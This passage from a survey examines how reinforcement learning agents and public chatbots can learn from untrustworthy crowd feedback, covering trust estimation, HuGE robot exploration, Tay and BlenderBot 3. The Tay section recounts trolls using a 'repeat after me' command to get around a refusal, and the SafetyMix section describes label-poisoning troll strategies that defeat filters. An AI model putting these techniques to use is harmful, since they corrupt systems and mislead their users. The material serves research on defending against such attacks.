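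More data would not remove the limit, because the votes fit "seven honest people and three liars" and "seven liars and three honest people" equally well. Changing the sign of every score in the reward model and of every trust value leaves the product α_k (r_A − r_B) the same, so every recorded vote is exactly as probable as before. Dawid and Skene's procedure has the same problem on yes-or-no questions, where swapping every true answer and turning every reliability C into 1 − C fits the data equally well. Hosseini and colleagues choose between the two solutions by starting with a reward model that scores everything at zero, so that the larger group of contributors determines the sign of the scores. When they started from large random scores instead, the method chose correctly in only 36% of runs with three reliable contributors and one adversary.

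Hosseini and colleagues also warn that persistent disagreement may be legitimate. If a minority of users sincerely prefers shorter answers, the method could give them negative trust and count each of their votes for a shorter answer as a vote for a longer one. Cobot's separate value functions would instead have given those users their share of influence.

### A few judgements by the requester

If a crowd splits into two camps that rate everything in opposite ways, the person who requested the ratings can estimate which camp is honest by judging some items personally. Suppose the requester judges five items, and each judgement has an 80% chance of matching the honest camp. A majority of the five will match the honest camp 94% of the time, regardless of the crowd's size.

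Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, proved that a version of this idea works against much cleverer opponents. In their setting, n workers rate n items, and the requester wants to find the best fraction β of them. Only a fraction α of the workers need to be reliable, and α may be well below one half. The rest can behave in any way at all: they can collude, and they can know exactly how the honest workers behave. Each worker rates k randomly assigned items and the requester rates k₀. If

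k ≥ Ω( 1 / (β α³ ε⁴) ) and k₀ ≥ Ω( log(1/(αβε)) / (β ε²) )

then, with a probability of at least 99%, the requester can pick out βn items whose average quality is at most ε below that of the true best βn. Quality runs from 0 to 1, and Ω means "at least a constant times", with the constant left unspecified.

The proof uses the fact that honest workers roughly agree on the ranking of the items and therefore form one large cluster. If 30% of workers are honest, there can be at most three separate clusters of that size, and the requester can use their own ratings to tell which one to trust. Two workers will rarely have rated the same items, so the program cannot compare them directly. Instead, it fills in the whole table of workers and items, under a constraint that favours tables in which many rows are alike. Another rule fixes how many items each worker can place in the top group, so that a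 spammer cannot gain influence by giving half of all items the highest rating when only a tenth deserve it.

The requester's judgements serve part of the purpose of gold questions, which are tasks with known answers that an operator mixes in to check contributors. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that gold questions make little sense for open-ended tasks, such as drawing an interesting picture, which have many equally good answers. A requester can still rate such a picture. In their method, the requester does so only after all the workers have finished, so dishonest workers cannot adapt to the ratings.

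Neither number in the bound grows with the size of the crowd, but each worker must still give a very large number of ratings. With α = 0.4, β = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, and with the unknown constants left out, the requester needs to give about 160 ratings and each worker about 19,500. Halving the honest fraction multiplies the workers' figure by eight. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the workers' part of the bound is probably not the best possible, but that the requester's part is close to it. The theorem shows that an honest minority can be enough in principle, but it does not give a practical number of ratings to ask of each worker.

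### Copied answers, short records and betrayal

The simulated contributors in these experiments mostly erred at random, each at a fixed rate. Most of the tests therefore used contributors whose errors were independent of each other and whose reliability stayed constant, but real contributors can make the same mistakes as each other and become more or less reliable over time.

Ann and Ben, who agreed on all 20 questions in the example above, might be one person with two accounts. Suppose that person tosses a coin for each question and enters the result twice, while the other three contributors are honest and right 70% of the time. Over many questions, the two accounts match the majority about 82% of the time and each honest person about 69%, because the two accounts supply two of the five votes. If the program then adopts the more likely answer to each question, it sides with the two accounts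 even when the other three all oppose them. It ends up rating the coin-tosser as perfect and the honest people as no better than chance. An agent with its own rewards could discover the mistake, and so could a requester who checked some answers.

Even with correct reliability estimates, copied answers distort the result. Suppose five accounts at 0.7 repeat one person's answer and an honest contributor at 0.9 disagrees. Adding up the weights as if the accounts were independent makes the copied answer seem 88% likely to be right, when the true probability is 21%. Steinhardt and colleagues allow the dishonest workers to copy each other freely and require independent errors only from the reliable ones. But reliable workers' errors may not be independent either, as when the sun on the office desks makes everybody feel too warm at once.

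Crowds also provide much less information about each person than the simulations did. The simulations used no more than ten contributors at a time, each of whom gave advice repeatedly, whereas most of Cobot's trainers gave feedback 20 times or fewer. After 20 checked answers, the estimate for someone with a reliability of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.10, so it could easily come out at 0.6 or 0.8. An estimate of 0.8 gives the person's advice more than three times as much weight as an estimate of 0.6.

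The initial estimate for newcomers matters for the same reason. If a new account starts at 0.5, as in CLUE, its yes-or-no votes have no effect until it has built up a record. A troll therefore gains nothing at first by replacing a pseudonym that has lost trust, but honest people who visit only once are ignored too. If new accounts start with full trust, as in the method of Hosseini and colleagues, a troll who can keep opening accounts always has some influence.

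A troll who always lies helps an agent that estimates reliability accurately, because the agent can invert the advice. One who lies at random half the time has no effect. When Hosseini and colleagues tested contributors who lied some of the time, the program reduced their weight instead of inverting their advice. To do harm, a troll has to be wrong when the agent expects them to be right, for example by giving good advice for a while and then switching to bad. With CLUE's count, a contributor who has given 100 correct recommendations has an estimated reliability of 0.99, which falls to one half only after 100 wrong ones.

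Forgetting old evidence shortens this period. The poster version of CLUE moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new result. If that fraction is 5%, the estimate falls below one half after 14 wrong recommendations. Yamagata and colleagues reduce the weight of past evidence by 2% at each step. The same fall would then take about 35 steps if every new result were equally informative and clearly negative. But forgetting quickly also lets a troll regain trust quickly and makes the estimates for honest people less steady.

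Forgetting does not help against a contributor who lies only when it matters. Love and colleagues mention an expert who gives correct advice when little is at stake and false advice when the reward is large, but their method assumes that this does not happen. If 95% of the advice concerns trivial decisions, such an expert keeps an estimated reliability of 0.95 indefinitely. This gives the expert a weight of 2.94, enough to overrule three honest people with reliabilities of 0.7, whose combined weight is 2.54, on the few important decisions. Separate estimates for each situation could expose the expert, but only after the agent had seen enough of the rare, high-stakes decisions to judge the advice on them. The guarantee of Steinhardt and colleagues has a similar gap because it concerns average quality. With ε at 0.1, a selection of 1,000 items could contain 100 worthless ones in place of perfect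 ones.

If the agent inverts advice from contributors with negative weights, a troll can also exploit that. The troll lies long enough to get a strongly negative weight, then tells the truth at a critical moment, and the agent does the opposite. A designer can prevent this by never letting a weight fall below zero, but then the agent can't learn from consistent liars.

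## HuGE: robots that use crowd advice only to decide where to explore

Besides working out whom to trust, a designer can limit what anyone's advice can change. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) does this with Human Guided Exploration, or HuGE, a method for robots that must reach a given goal, such as an open cabinet door. A reward normally both defines success and leads the agent there in small steps. In HuGE, the operator defines success by specifying the goal, and the crowd only helps the robot decide where to explore to reach it.

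The robot needs that help because a reward given only at the goal comes too rarely. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet in that order, so it has no success to learn from. An agent that seeks out unfamiliar situations may eventually succeed, but it also explores everything else.

### One training cycle

In Four Rooms, one of the simulated tasks, an agent starts in one room and must pass through two others to reach a goal in the fourth. Each training cycle has five steps.

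1. The program picks a place that the agent has already visited, favouring places with a low estimated distance to the goal. Torne and colleagues call this place a breadcrumb.
2. The agent uses its current policy to travel to the breadcrumb, then moves at random for a fixed number of steps. If the breadcrumb was near a doorway, some of these moves may take it into a new room.
3. The program stores the trip and relabels it. Suppose the agent was aiming for somewhere else but passed through A, B and C. The trip still shows which actions lead from A to B and from B to C, so the program saves them as examples of how to reach B and C. The name for this is hindsight relabelling.
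4. The policy, which takes both the current place and a destination as inputs, learns to imitate the examples.
5. From time to time, contributors see two states that the agent has reached, along with the goal. They click on the state nearer the goal or on "I don't know". Their answers train the goal selector, the model that estimates the distances for step 1.

The goal selector uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with a shorter distance taking the place of a higher score. If d(b) is the estimated distance from place b to the goal, the chance of choosing b as the breadcrumb is

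P(b) = e^(−α d(b)) / Σ e^(−α d(b′))

where the sum runs over all visited places b′. The number α sets how closely the program follows the goal selector. At α = 0, every visited place is equally likely.

Steps 3 and 4 don't use the contributors' answers. If the crowd sends the agent to the wrong room, the agent learns a correct route to that room, but it doesn't learn to prefer that room when the operator asks for the goal. Every visited place also keeps some chance of being selected, so the agent should find the goal eventually. Torne and colleagues say that the policy converges to the optimal solution even with incorrect feedback. "Optimal" may be too strong, since the agent also imitates its own detours.

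### Using the same answers as a reward

An agent that maximises a reward model goes wherever the predicted reward is highest. When Torne and colleagues added heavy noise to the answers in Four Rooms, the goal selector's map had three places that looked close to the goal, but only one of them was. An agent rewarded according to this map could settle at one of the other two. Torne said in MIT News' *New method uses crowdsourced feedback to help train robots* that an agent optimising such a model "would take the reward function too seriously". HuGE instead sent its agent to explore around all three places, and the agent learned to reach each of them, including the goal.

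The researchers compared HuGE with other methods on six simulated tasks. A program answered the comparisons using a hand-written distance measure. Two tasks involved navigation, and in the other four a robot arm pushed a puck around walls, operated kitchen doors, stacked three blocks or built a small castle. The table gives the average remaining distance to the goal over four runs. Each task has its own scale, and lower is better.

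| Task | HuGE | Answers used as a reward | Distance measure used as a reward | Hindsight relabelling without advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 1.15 |
| Maze | 0.8 | 18.5 | 0.0 | 29.6 |
| Pushing | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 3.43 | 2.84 | 11.72 |
| Stacking | 0.0 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 4.1 |
| Castle | 0.36 | 12.54 | 12.75 | 12.87 |

HuGE came closest in every task except the maze. The agents that used the answers as a reward never completed Four Rooms, the maze or the pushing task, but they also used a different learning algorithm, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of keeping advice out of the reward. It also doesn't show how well HuGE tolerates errors in the advice, because the researchers seem to have added noise only in separate experiments. The last column is a cleaner comparison, since those agents learned from their own trips as HuGE's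 did but had no breadcrumbs, and it is good evidence that guided exploration helps when the guidance is sound.

### The crowd and the real robots

The crowd was 109 unpaid acquaintances of the researchers in 13 countries, 78 of them in the United States or Spain. The researchers suggested that each person make 30 comparisons, which took under two minutes, and collected 2,678 answers. In the simulated kitchen, these answers guided an agent that had started from five demonstrations. It did better than an agent guided by the answering program and one guided by 1,670 answers from four people. The larger crowd also gave more answers, so its variety may not explain the difference. The researchers' acquaintances had little reason to troll, so the experiment tested the effect of inexperienced and careless contributors but not malicious ones.

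According to the paper, a single person advised the robot in each test on real robot arms, although MIT News reports that the crowd's data also trained them. One arm learned to pick up and place socks in 20 to 30 hours, with about 130 comparisons from its adviser. The other learned to draw the letter U in six hours, with 150 comparisons. Both arms started from five imperfect demonstrations.

Paid crowds advised real robots in a follow-up by Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023), *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*. HuGE assumes that somebody puts everything back after each attempt. Without these resets, it often chose places that the agent couldn't reach from where it was, and the agent got stuck. The new method, GEAR, considers only places that the robot's records suggest it can reach. Forty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small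 online tasks, gave 453 comparisons over eight hours to a wheeled robot learning to cross a living room. Another 22 workers gave 200 comparisons in an hour to an arm learning to push a bowl. Each robot also had about ten demonstrations, and both learned their tasks.

Balsells and colleagues paid 50 cents for a set of twelve questions, four of which were gold questions. They allowed workers at most one wrong answer and one "I don't know" on those four, and rejected anyone who did worse. In a simulated version of the experiment, 12 of 78 workers did not meet the requirements. Someone who picks left or right at random would pass the gold questions 31% of the time. The gold questions came from a separate control task, so a troll who noticed this could answer them correctly and lie on the other eight.

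### Random error and consistent lies

To test HuGE with bad advice, Torne and colleagues again used Four Rooms and the answering program. They added random noise of up to 1 unit to the distances the program used to choose its answers, in a maze where the start is about 1.6 units from the goal. The agent reached the goal at every noise level, but took longer as the noise grew.

Sparse advice had a similar effect. When the program gave answers less often, the agent needed fewer answers in total but more steps. Five answers per round worked about as well as 100, but one was too few. When the researchers stopped training the goal selector before the agent had reached the last room, the agent still succeeded, but much more slowly. Late answers should do little harm, because they are about two recorded states, not the robot's current behavior.

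None of these tests included a contributor who lies consistently. Random noise of this kind can't make an answer more likely to be wrong than right. For two places half a unit apart, roughly the distance between neighbouring rooms, noise with a standard deviation of 1 that affects each distance separately leaves the answers right about 64% of the time. With enough answers, the goal selector can still learn which place is nearer.

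Consistent lies can reverse the goal selector's ranking of places. Suppose the agent has visited three places, at distances of 1, 2 and 4 from the goal, and can make progress only from the nearest. Trolls' lies make the goal selector swap the nearest and farthest places. The table shows how many tries the agent needs, on average, before it starts from the nearest place.

| | Correct distances | All distances equal | Swapped distances |
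|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 1.4 | 3 | 28 |
| α = 3 | 1.05 | 3 | 8,500 |

Random errors tend to make the estimated distances more alike, so at worst the agent needs about three tries, the same as with no advice. Lies can do much more damage, especially if the program follows the goal selector closely. The agent also keeps adding new places around the dead end to its list, which makes it even less likely to pick the right one. Lies still only slow the agent down, but a real robot may never have enough time to make up for the delay.

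HuGE puts all the answers into one model without estimating each contributor's reliability, so trolls who supply nearly half the answers can reverse even an easy comparison. One person could supply that many if there is no limit on answers per person.

Honest people can also mislead consistently, for example by choosing the place that looks nearer when a wall is in the way. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the harmless-looking rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up" made learning significantly worse in a simple game without threats.

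One remedy is to make some tries without advice. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) works out the odds for language models that receive hints on problems with checkable answers. If an unguided try succeeds with probability p and a guided one with probability s, the chance of at least one success in K unguided and K_g guided tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K (1 − s)^(K_g)

For the same total number of tries, guidance helps if and only if a guided try's chance of success, s, is greater than an unguided try's, p. If p is 5%, sixteen unguided tries have a 56% chance of at least one success. Replacing eight of them with guided tries raises that chance to 96% if s is 30%, and lowers it to 34% if the hints are so bad that guided tries never succeed. HuGE could similarly limit the damage from trolls by choosing a fixed share of its breadcrumbs without the goal selector.

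### When exploration is dangerous

Wrong answers can cause damage as well as waste time if the robot can break something. HuGE's crowd can send a robot directly only to places it has already visited, but trolls could keep sending it back to the top of a staircase. It would then move at random and might fall, even though its policy has learned nothing false.

Balsells and colleagues acknowledge that real-world exploration can be unsafe and potentially catastrophic. Their wheeled robot had a separate collision-avoidance system that used a depth camera, so the crowd's answers could not make it hit furniture. *OHP-RL* (2026) instead has a person step in when a real robot arm behaves badly, and the robot treats each intervention as a sign of what the person prefers. This suits a trusted supervisor better than an anonymous crowd, because a troll allowed to intervene could directly cause an accident.

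Some mistakes are harmless but can't be undone during an attempt. When the robot arm was learning to draw a U, every stray mark stayed on the board until the attempt ended, so Torne and colleagues allowed only a few random steps at a time.

### Goals that need no human judge

HuGE keeps the crowd out of the objective only if the operator can specify the goal without the crowd. This is easy for a position in a maze, the order of stacked blocks or the angle of a microwave door, because a program can check each of them. It was harder for the drawing task. The researchers had no formula for a good U, so two people scored the results from 0 to 10.

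A language model's goal is checkable when a program can mark its answers right or wrong, as in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*. Helpfulness has no such test, and if developers fit a chatbot's reward model to user ratings, false ratings can change the chatbot's training goal.

A checkable goal can also leave out things that people care about. Suppose the goal covers only the microwave door, and the robot breaks a plate on the way to opening it. Contributors might mark the states with the broken plate as worse, but this would affect only where the robot explores. Honest contributors couldn't correct the goal, because the restriction that stops trolls from changing it applies to everyone.

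### Later systems

Few later systems combine a real crowd with advice that affects only exploration. *CueLearner* (2025) uses human feedback to guide exploration when rewards are rare, but it uses a small set of labels instead of a crowd. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a robot a bonus for visiting states that it has rarely seen and that people seem to like, based on their comparisons. The bonus fades during training, but the robot also learns from a reward model fitted to the same comparisons, so false answers could still teach it the wrong goal. The better of *SENIOR*'s two versions averaged 97% success on six simulated tasks, but a script that knew the true reward gave the answers, so the result doesn't show how the method handles human error. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) does use feedback from many people. It fits a reward model to each person's feedback and combines the models' outputs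 by vote, but it uses the result as a reward.

Other researchers have replaced the human advisers with AI models. *LLM-Guided Task- and Affordance-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses language models to guide a robot's exploration. *SPEAR* (2026) uses a model that processes images and text to compare the robot's attempts, then trains a reward model on its answers. This removes the trolls, but if one model answers every question, its mistakes are likely to be consistent, so asking it more questions won't average them out.

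*CrowdMAPS* (Song, Chandirasekar and colleagues, 2026) did use a real crowd. Its 47 participants, most of whom had no experience with robot arms, viewed recorded situations from real robot tasks and moved a virtual arm to show what else the robot could have done next. Training on nine of these suggestions per situation, along with the action the robot had actually taken, raised the robot's average success rate from 39% to 74%. Unlike HuGE's breadcrumbs, these suggestions were actions for the robot to imitate, so a bad one could teach it a bad movement. A researcher checked every submission by hand and accepted between 51% and 98% of them, depending on the task. Some of the rejected actions may have been workable, because the researcher also rejected actions that did not fit the chosen strategy. In the four tasks with timing records, participants took a median of 7 to 12 seconds per submission,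 so checking each one could take a large share of the total working time.

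## Public chatbots taught by anyone: Tay and BlenderBot 3

A chatbot that talks to hundreds of thousands of strangers receives too many messages and ratings to check by hand, so developers who want it to learn from the public need another way to decide whose to use. Microsoft's Tay, released in 2016, became the standard example of the danger of hostile users, although how much they taught it remains unclear. Meta released BlenderBot 3 in 2022 and published far more about its users than Microsoft had about Tay's, including how many were hostile and how well filters could clean up the ratings users gave.

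### Tay's sixteen hours

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated the speech of a 19-year-old American, on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), engineers had trained it on anonymised public data and on material by professional comedians, and planned for it to learn more language from its conversations. Microsoft told the public that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it.

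Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog, reconstructed the day from posts on Twitter and on 4chan, a forum that requires neither membership nor real names. Forum users opened a thread about Tay that morning and spent hours trying to provoke it, more or less at random. Late in the afternoon a Twitter user accidentally discovered that Tay would post whatever text followed the command "repeat after me". Five minutes later someone posted instructions on 4chan. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a user who tried to get Tay to make an anti-Semitic remark, got a refusal, and then used the command. Tay would also circle a face in a photograph and add a caption, and trolls sent it pictures of Hitler.

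Microsoft took Tay offline about 16 hours after launch, by which time it had sent more than 95,000 tweets. The company apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). WGBH (2016) reported that a spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". A week later Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing, and soon withdrew it again. Tay's successor, Zo, avoided politics and religion, and left the conversation if a user kept pressing.

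### Learning or repetition

A program that repeats a sentence on command has not learned anything, because its policy does not change. Poisoning would require Tay to store what the trolls typed and use it in replies to other people.

Many accounts treat Tay as a case of poisoning. BuzzFeed News wrote that Tay absorbed the abuse as part of its learning process, and IEEE Spectrum wrote that it internalised some of the language. PromptRiskDB, reproducing an entry from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, records that the trolls skewed Tay's dataset. The evidence usually cited is a reply that nobody had dictated. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism".

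Other writers found that Tay's offensive tweets were mostly copied from users. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) traced many of the nastiest tweets, but not all, to the repeat command. *Repeat After Me*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, argues that the trolls exploited a software flaw and did not change what Tay believed or preferred. Exploring Possibility Space first claimed that repeated text entered Tay's language system and could turn up in later conversations, but withdrew the claim after searching for examples of such reuse and finding none.

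The Gervais reply is weak evidence of poisoning. Hitler and totalitarianism often appear together in ordinary text, so a program that joins phrases from a large collection could produce the sentence without influence from trolls. Tay was also inconsistent. Within 15 hours it called feminism a "cult" and said "i love feminism now". A proper test would have put the same questions to Tay from new accounts before and after the campaign, or traced particular replies to particular users. Outsiders could do neither, and Microsoft declined to tell the broadcaster NPR how the algorithm worked. The trolls certainly got Tay to post their messages, and repetition seems enough to explain most of the worst tweets. It remains unknown whether the trolls changed what Tay said to anyone else.

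A smaller chatbot is a clearer, though anecdotal, case of learning from a troll. Its developer, whose comment Exploring Possibility Space quotes, reported that the program began making racist remarks a day or two after going live. From the logs, the developer attributed this to one particularly hostile user. The developer left the program running, and after a few months of other conversations it made such remarks less often, but had not stopped. We would expect this from a program that learns from every message it receives. If a troll types 500 of the first 1,000 messages, the troll's share is half, and it falls to 5% only after other people send 9,000 more.

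### A chatbot that learned in batches

Meta's researchers cited Tay when they planned for hostile users of BlenderBot 3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. In August 2022 they opened it to adults in the United States on a public website. It could search the internet and keep notes on what people had told it. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue that conversations with paid workers are too expensive to collect on a very large scale and may not reflect what the public wants to talk about.

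The title of the BlenderBot 3 paper describes an agent that "continually" learns, but according to a footnote, training would happen in large batches and the model would not update during use. This removed the danger people feared from Tay, that one visitor's abuse could retrain the chatbot before the next visitor arrived, and gave the researchers time to inspect and filter the data.

Users could give any of the chatbot's messages a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs down, they could pick a reason, such as that the message was off topic, nonsensical or inappropriate. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) describe more than 353,000 conversations that people had agreed to share, with 6.2 million messages and 155,000 items of feedback. Their experiments used the 227,637 conversations collected up to 17 November 2022. In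 that set, 31% of users gave at least one rating, and the ratings covered about 4% of the chatbot's messages, far more than the 0.1% of replies that users of Meta's later chatbot marked with a heart.

### Hostile conversations and sincere ratings

To estimate how much of the crowd was hostile, Xu and colleagues ran all the conversations through a safety classifier, a program that flags offensive text. They called a conversation adversarial if the classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. By this measure roughly 30% were adversarial. (In the set used for experiments, the exact share was 26%.)

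The figure depends heavily on the cut-off, which Xu and colleagues call relatively arbitrary. Lowering it from 5% to 2% raises the share to 42%, and lowering it to 1% raises the share to 47%. Under the 5% rule, a single flagged message in a conversation of fewer than 20 messages was enough to classify someone as adversarial. The adversarial group therefore probably included people who swore once or tested a sensitive topic, along with those who sent abuse throughout.

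Publicity also affected how people behaved. Hostile conversations were much rarer before the launch, when the researchers recruited a small group of users through advertisements. After news coverage and social media posts, many visitors wanted to argue about politics or about Meta and its chief executive. Xu and colleagues contrast this with LIGHT, a text game that scored people on how well they played their characters, in which most users behaved well. Developers may therefore be able to reduce trolling before any filter runs by changing the setting in which people meet the chatbot.

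Three paid workers then judged each message in samples of the conversations, and the majority decided its rating. They rated 75% of users' messages as good in standard conversations but only 45% in adversarial ones, where they rated 23% as inappropriate. The share of the chatbot's own messages rated good dropped less, from 85% to 77%.

A person who insults a chatbot may still rate it honestly, so Xu and colleagues checked the ratings separately by having the paid workers judge messages that users had already rated.

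| User's rating of the chatbot's message | Workers called it good, standard conversations | Workers called it good, adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 77% |
| Thumbs up | 92% | 81% |
| Down: inappropriate | 44% | 50% |
| Down: off topic | 39% | 36% |
| Down: nonsensical | 54% | 48% |
| Down: other | 71% | 66% |

In adversarial conversations, the messages users liked were better than the rest and the ones they disliked were worse, the reverse of what we would expect if the users had mostly been lying. A message that such a user marked as off topic was bad 64% of the time, compared with 23% for an unrated message. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of this feedback was genuine.

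Thumbs up were less reliable in adversarial conversations. In standard conversations, the odds that a message was good were about twice as high if a user had liked it as if nobody had rated it, but in adversarial conversations they were only 1.3 times as high. Some people may have been rewarding the chatbot for misbehaving. The "inappropriate" label was also slightly less reliable in adversarial conversations. Even in standard ones, though, the workers disagreed with it 44% of the time, so much of the disagreement must come from honest differences about what counts as inappropriate.

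A developer who discarded every rating from rude users would therefore lose useful complaints. The developer needs to know whether a person's ratings are reliable, which is separate from whether the person is polite.

### Seven kinds of contributor

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, built SafetyMix, a test of which filters can remove false labels. The task is to train a classifier to separate safe messages from unsafe ones. Simulated users supply both the messages and the labels. Paid workers wrote the messages and were asked to make half of them hard to classify, for example by writing something cruel without swear words.

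Honest users, called helpers, label everything correctly. Ju and colleagues define six kinds of troll:

| Type | Messages submitted | Labels given |
|---|---|---|
| Standard troll | Ordinary, safe and unsafe | Wrong 80% of the time |
| Master troll | Difficult, safe and unsafe | Wrong 80% of the time |
| Lazy troll | Ordinary, safe and unsafe | Random 80% of the time |
| Safe troll | Ordinary and difficult, safe and unsafe | Always "safe" |
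| Unsafe troll | Ordinary and difficult, safe and unsafe | Always "unsafe" |
| Gaslight troll | Difficult and unsafe only | Always "safe" |

The lazy troll is merely careless in the terms used here. Half of its random labels are right, so its reliability is 60%, compared with 20% for the standard troll. A single reliability figure is misleading for the safe troll. One message in ten in the original collection was unsafe, so someone who marks everything safe in such a collection is right 90% of the time but wrong about every unsafe message, which is what the classifier is meant to detect.

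In each test, half the users were helpers and half were trolls of one kind. To make the task hard, Ju and colleagues used only 200 training messages, about ten per user, or roughly 20 users. They measured the classifier's errors on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, giving the safe and unsafe groups equal weight. Without this weighting, a classifier that labelled every message safe would have scored 90% accuracy.

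### Filtering messages and filtering people

Nobody running a real chatbot has a list of the correct labels, so most of the filters begin by producing a second estimate of each label. Ju and colleagues divided the training messages into several parts, trained a classifier on all but one of them, and used it to predict the labels in the remaining part. They repeated this until every message had a prediction from a classifier that had not seen its label, because a classifier can memorise a false label and reproduce it.

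The simplest filters act on single examples. Per-example removal deletes a message if the user's label differs from the prediction, and a variant keeps the message but flips the label. Soft bootstrapping keeps every message and trains on a weighted average of the label and the prediction. If the user's label is 1, the prediction is 0.3 and the label has a weight of 0.8, the classifier trains towards 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86.

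Other filters use a person's whole record. Per-user removal deletes everything from a user whose labels too often differ from the predictions. The combined filter does this too, but it can use a more lenient limit because it then checks the remaining users' messages one by one.

A user's record helps because ten disagreements are much stronger evidence about that person than one. Suppose the predictions are right 70% of the time, which is about the accuracy of training with no filter when half the users are standard trolls. They would differ from 30% of a helper's labels and 62% of a standard troll's. Removing anyone with at least five disagreements in ten labels would exclude 87% of the trolls and 15% of the helpers. A filter that judges each message separately would delete 62% of the trolls' labels and 30% of the helpers'.

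The third user-level method, soft per-user robust removal, avoids an all-or-nothing verdict on each person. It gives every message x a score:

score(x) = α f(x) + (1 − α) g(the same user's other examples)

Here f(x) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the label the user chose, and g is the average of f over the user's other messages. The weight α ranges from 0, where only g counts, to 1, where only f counts. Suppose a user marks a message unsafe and the classifier gives that label a probability of 0.6, but the user's other labels average only 0.2. With α at 0.5, the score is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. A filter that deletes anything below 0.5 would remove the message, even though its own f is above the threshold. The same label from a user with an average of 0.9 would score 0.75, and the message would be kept.

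The table shows the classifier's final error rate after each kind of filtering. "Perfect" means the researchers removed the bad data using their knowledge of who the trolls were.

| Other half of the crowd | No filter | Per-example removal | Per-user removal | Combined | Soft score | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard trolls | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Master trolls | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
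| Lazy trolls | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Safe trolls | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Unsafe trolls | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Gaslight trolls | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

Against standard trolls, the combined filter reduced the error from 31% to 12%, compared with 8% for perfect removal. Removing whole users did worse than removing single examples, because a standard troll still labels one message in five correctly, and discarding a user removes about ten messages from an already small training set. When all the users were helpers, the combined filter raised the error only slightly, from 4% to 5%.

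Even the combined filter, which found 83% of the standard trolls' examples, made many mistakes, and 46% of what it deleted was good data. A developer with millions of ratings may accept that loss more easily than one with 200.

These results also depend on the trolls sometimes telling the truth. When half the users give wrong labels 80% of the time, 40% of all labels are false, and the classifier can still learn from the true majority. Ju and colleagues found that when half of all labels were false, the classifier did no better than chance. As in the experiments on estimating whom to trust, a filter that relies on agreement needs more honest input than false input.

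### Trolls who vouch for harmful text

None of the six filters helped against gaslight trolls. With no filter, these trolls raised the classifier's error from 4% to 21%. Soft bootstrapping left the error at 21%, and the other five filters increased it to between 28% and 38%.

The filters treat disagreement with the classifier as a sign of lying, but these trolls can skew the classifier's predictions. Suppose helpers send 100 messages, ten of them harmful and all correctly labelled, and gaslight trolls send another 100, all harmful and marked safe. The training set then contains 110 harmful messages, 91% of them labelled "safe". A classifier trained on this set will tend to label harmful messages safe. When a helper marks a harmful message as unsafe, the classifier may therefore disagree, and the filter then deletes one of the few correct warnings.

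The measurements for per-example removal fit this account. It detected only 12% of the trolls' examples, and 71% of the examples it deleted came from honest users. In a set with 100 troll examples, it would delete about 12 of them and 29 honest ones. If those 29 include several of the ten correct warnings, the classifier has few examples left from which to learn what harmful text looks like. The soft score detected only 7% of the trolls' examples. A gaslight troll whose labels match the predictions has an excellent record, so averaging over that record helps the troll avoid detection.

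The result for per-user removal is harder to explain. It found 63% of the trolls' examples and deleted nothing from honest users, yet it left the highest error, 38%. Ju and colleagues suggest that this is partly due to the one-sided labels and partly to the lack of correctly labelled examples of such difficult messages. The second reason cannot fully explain the error, because perfect removal also left no such examples and still brought the error down to 5%. The choice of filter settings may have contributed, because the researchers chose them using a separate set of 24 messages whose labels also came from the mixed crowd. If many of those labels wrongly mark harmful text as safe, the best-scoring settings are the ones that produce a classifier with the same fault.

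Perfect removal worked so well because it used information that did not come from the crowd. A developer could get some of the same benefit from a small set of messages with trusted labels, used either as gold questions or to choose the filter's settings, but the SafetyMix experiments did not test this.

The gaslight case is more common than its name suggests, because it doesn't require anyone to mark an insult as acceptable. A chatbot that learns by imitating its users treats every message as an example of how to talk, so using an insult for imitation has the same effect as marking it acceptable. If Tay did learn from its conversations, it was in this position.

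Ju and colleagues also tried their approach on real messages to BlenderBot 3. Paid workers judged 527 messages from 81 conversations. A filter that took the rest of a user's messages into account was better at finding the bad ones than a filter that looked at each message separately. Both used a safety classifier trained on other data, so the trolls in the sample could not influence it. The advantage of using a user's other messages supports the idea that troublesome users tend to offend repeatedly. It is weaker evidence about false ratings, since the task was to find bad messages, not dishonest labels.

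### What filtering added in BlenderBot 3x

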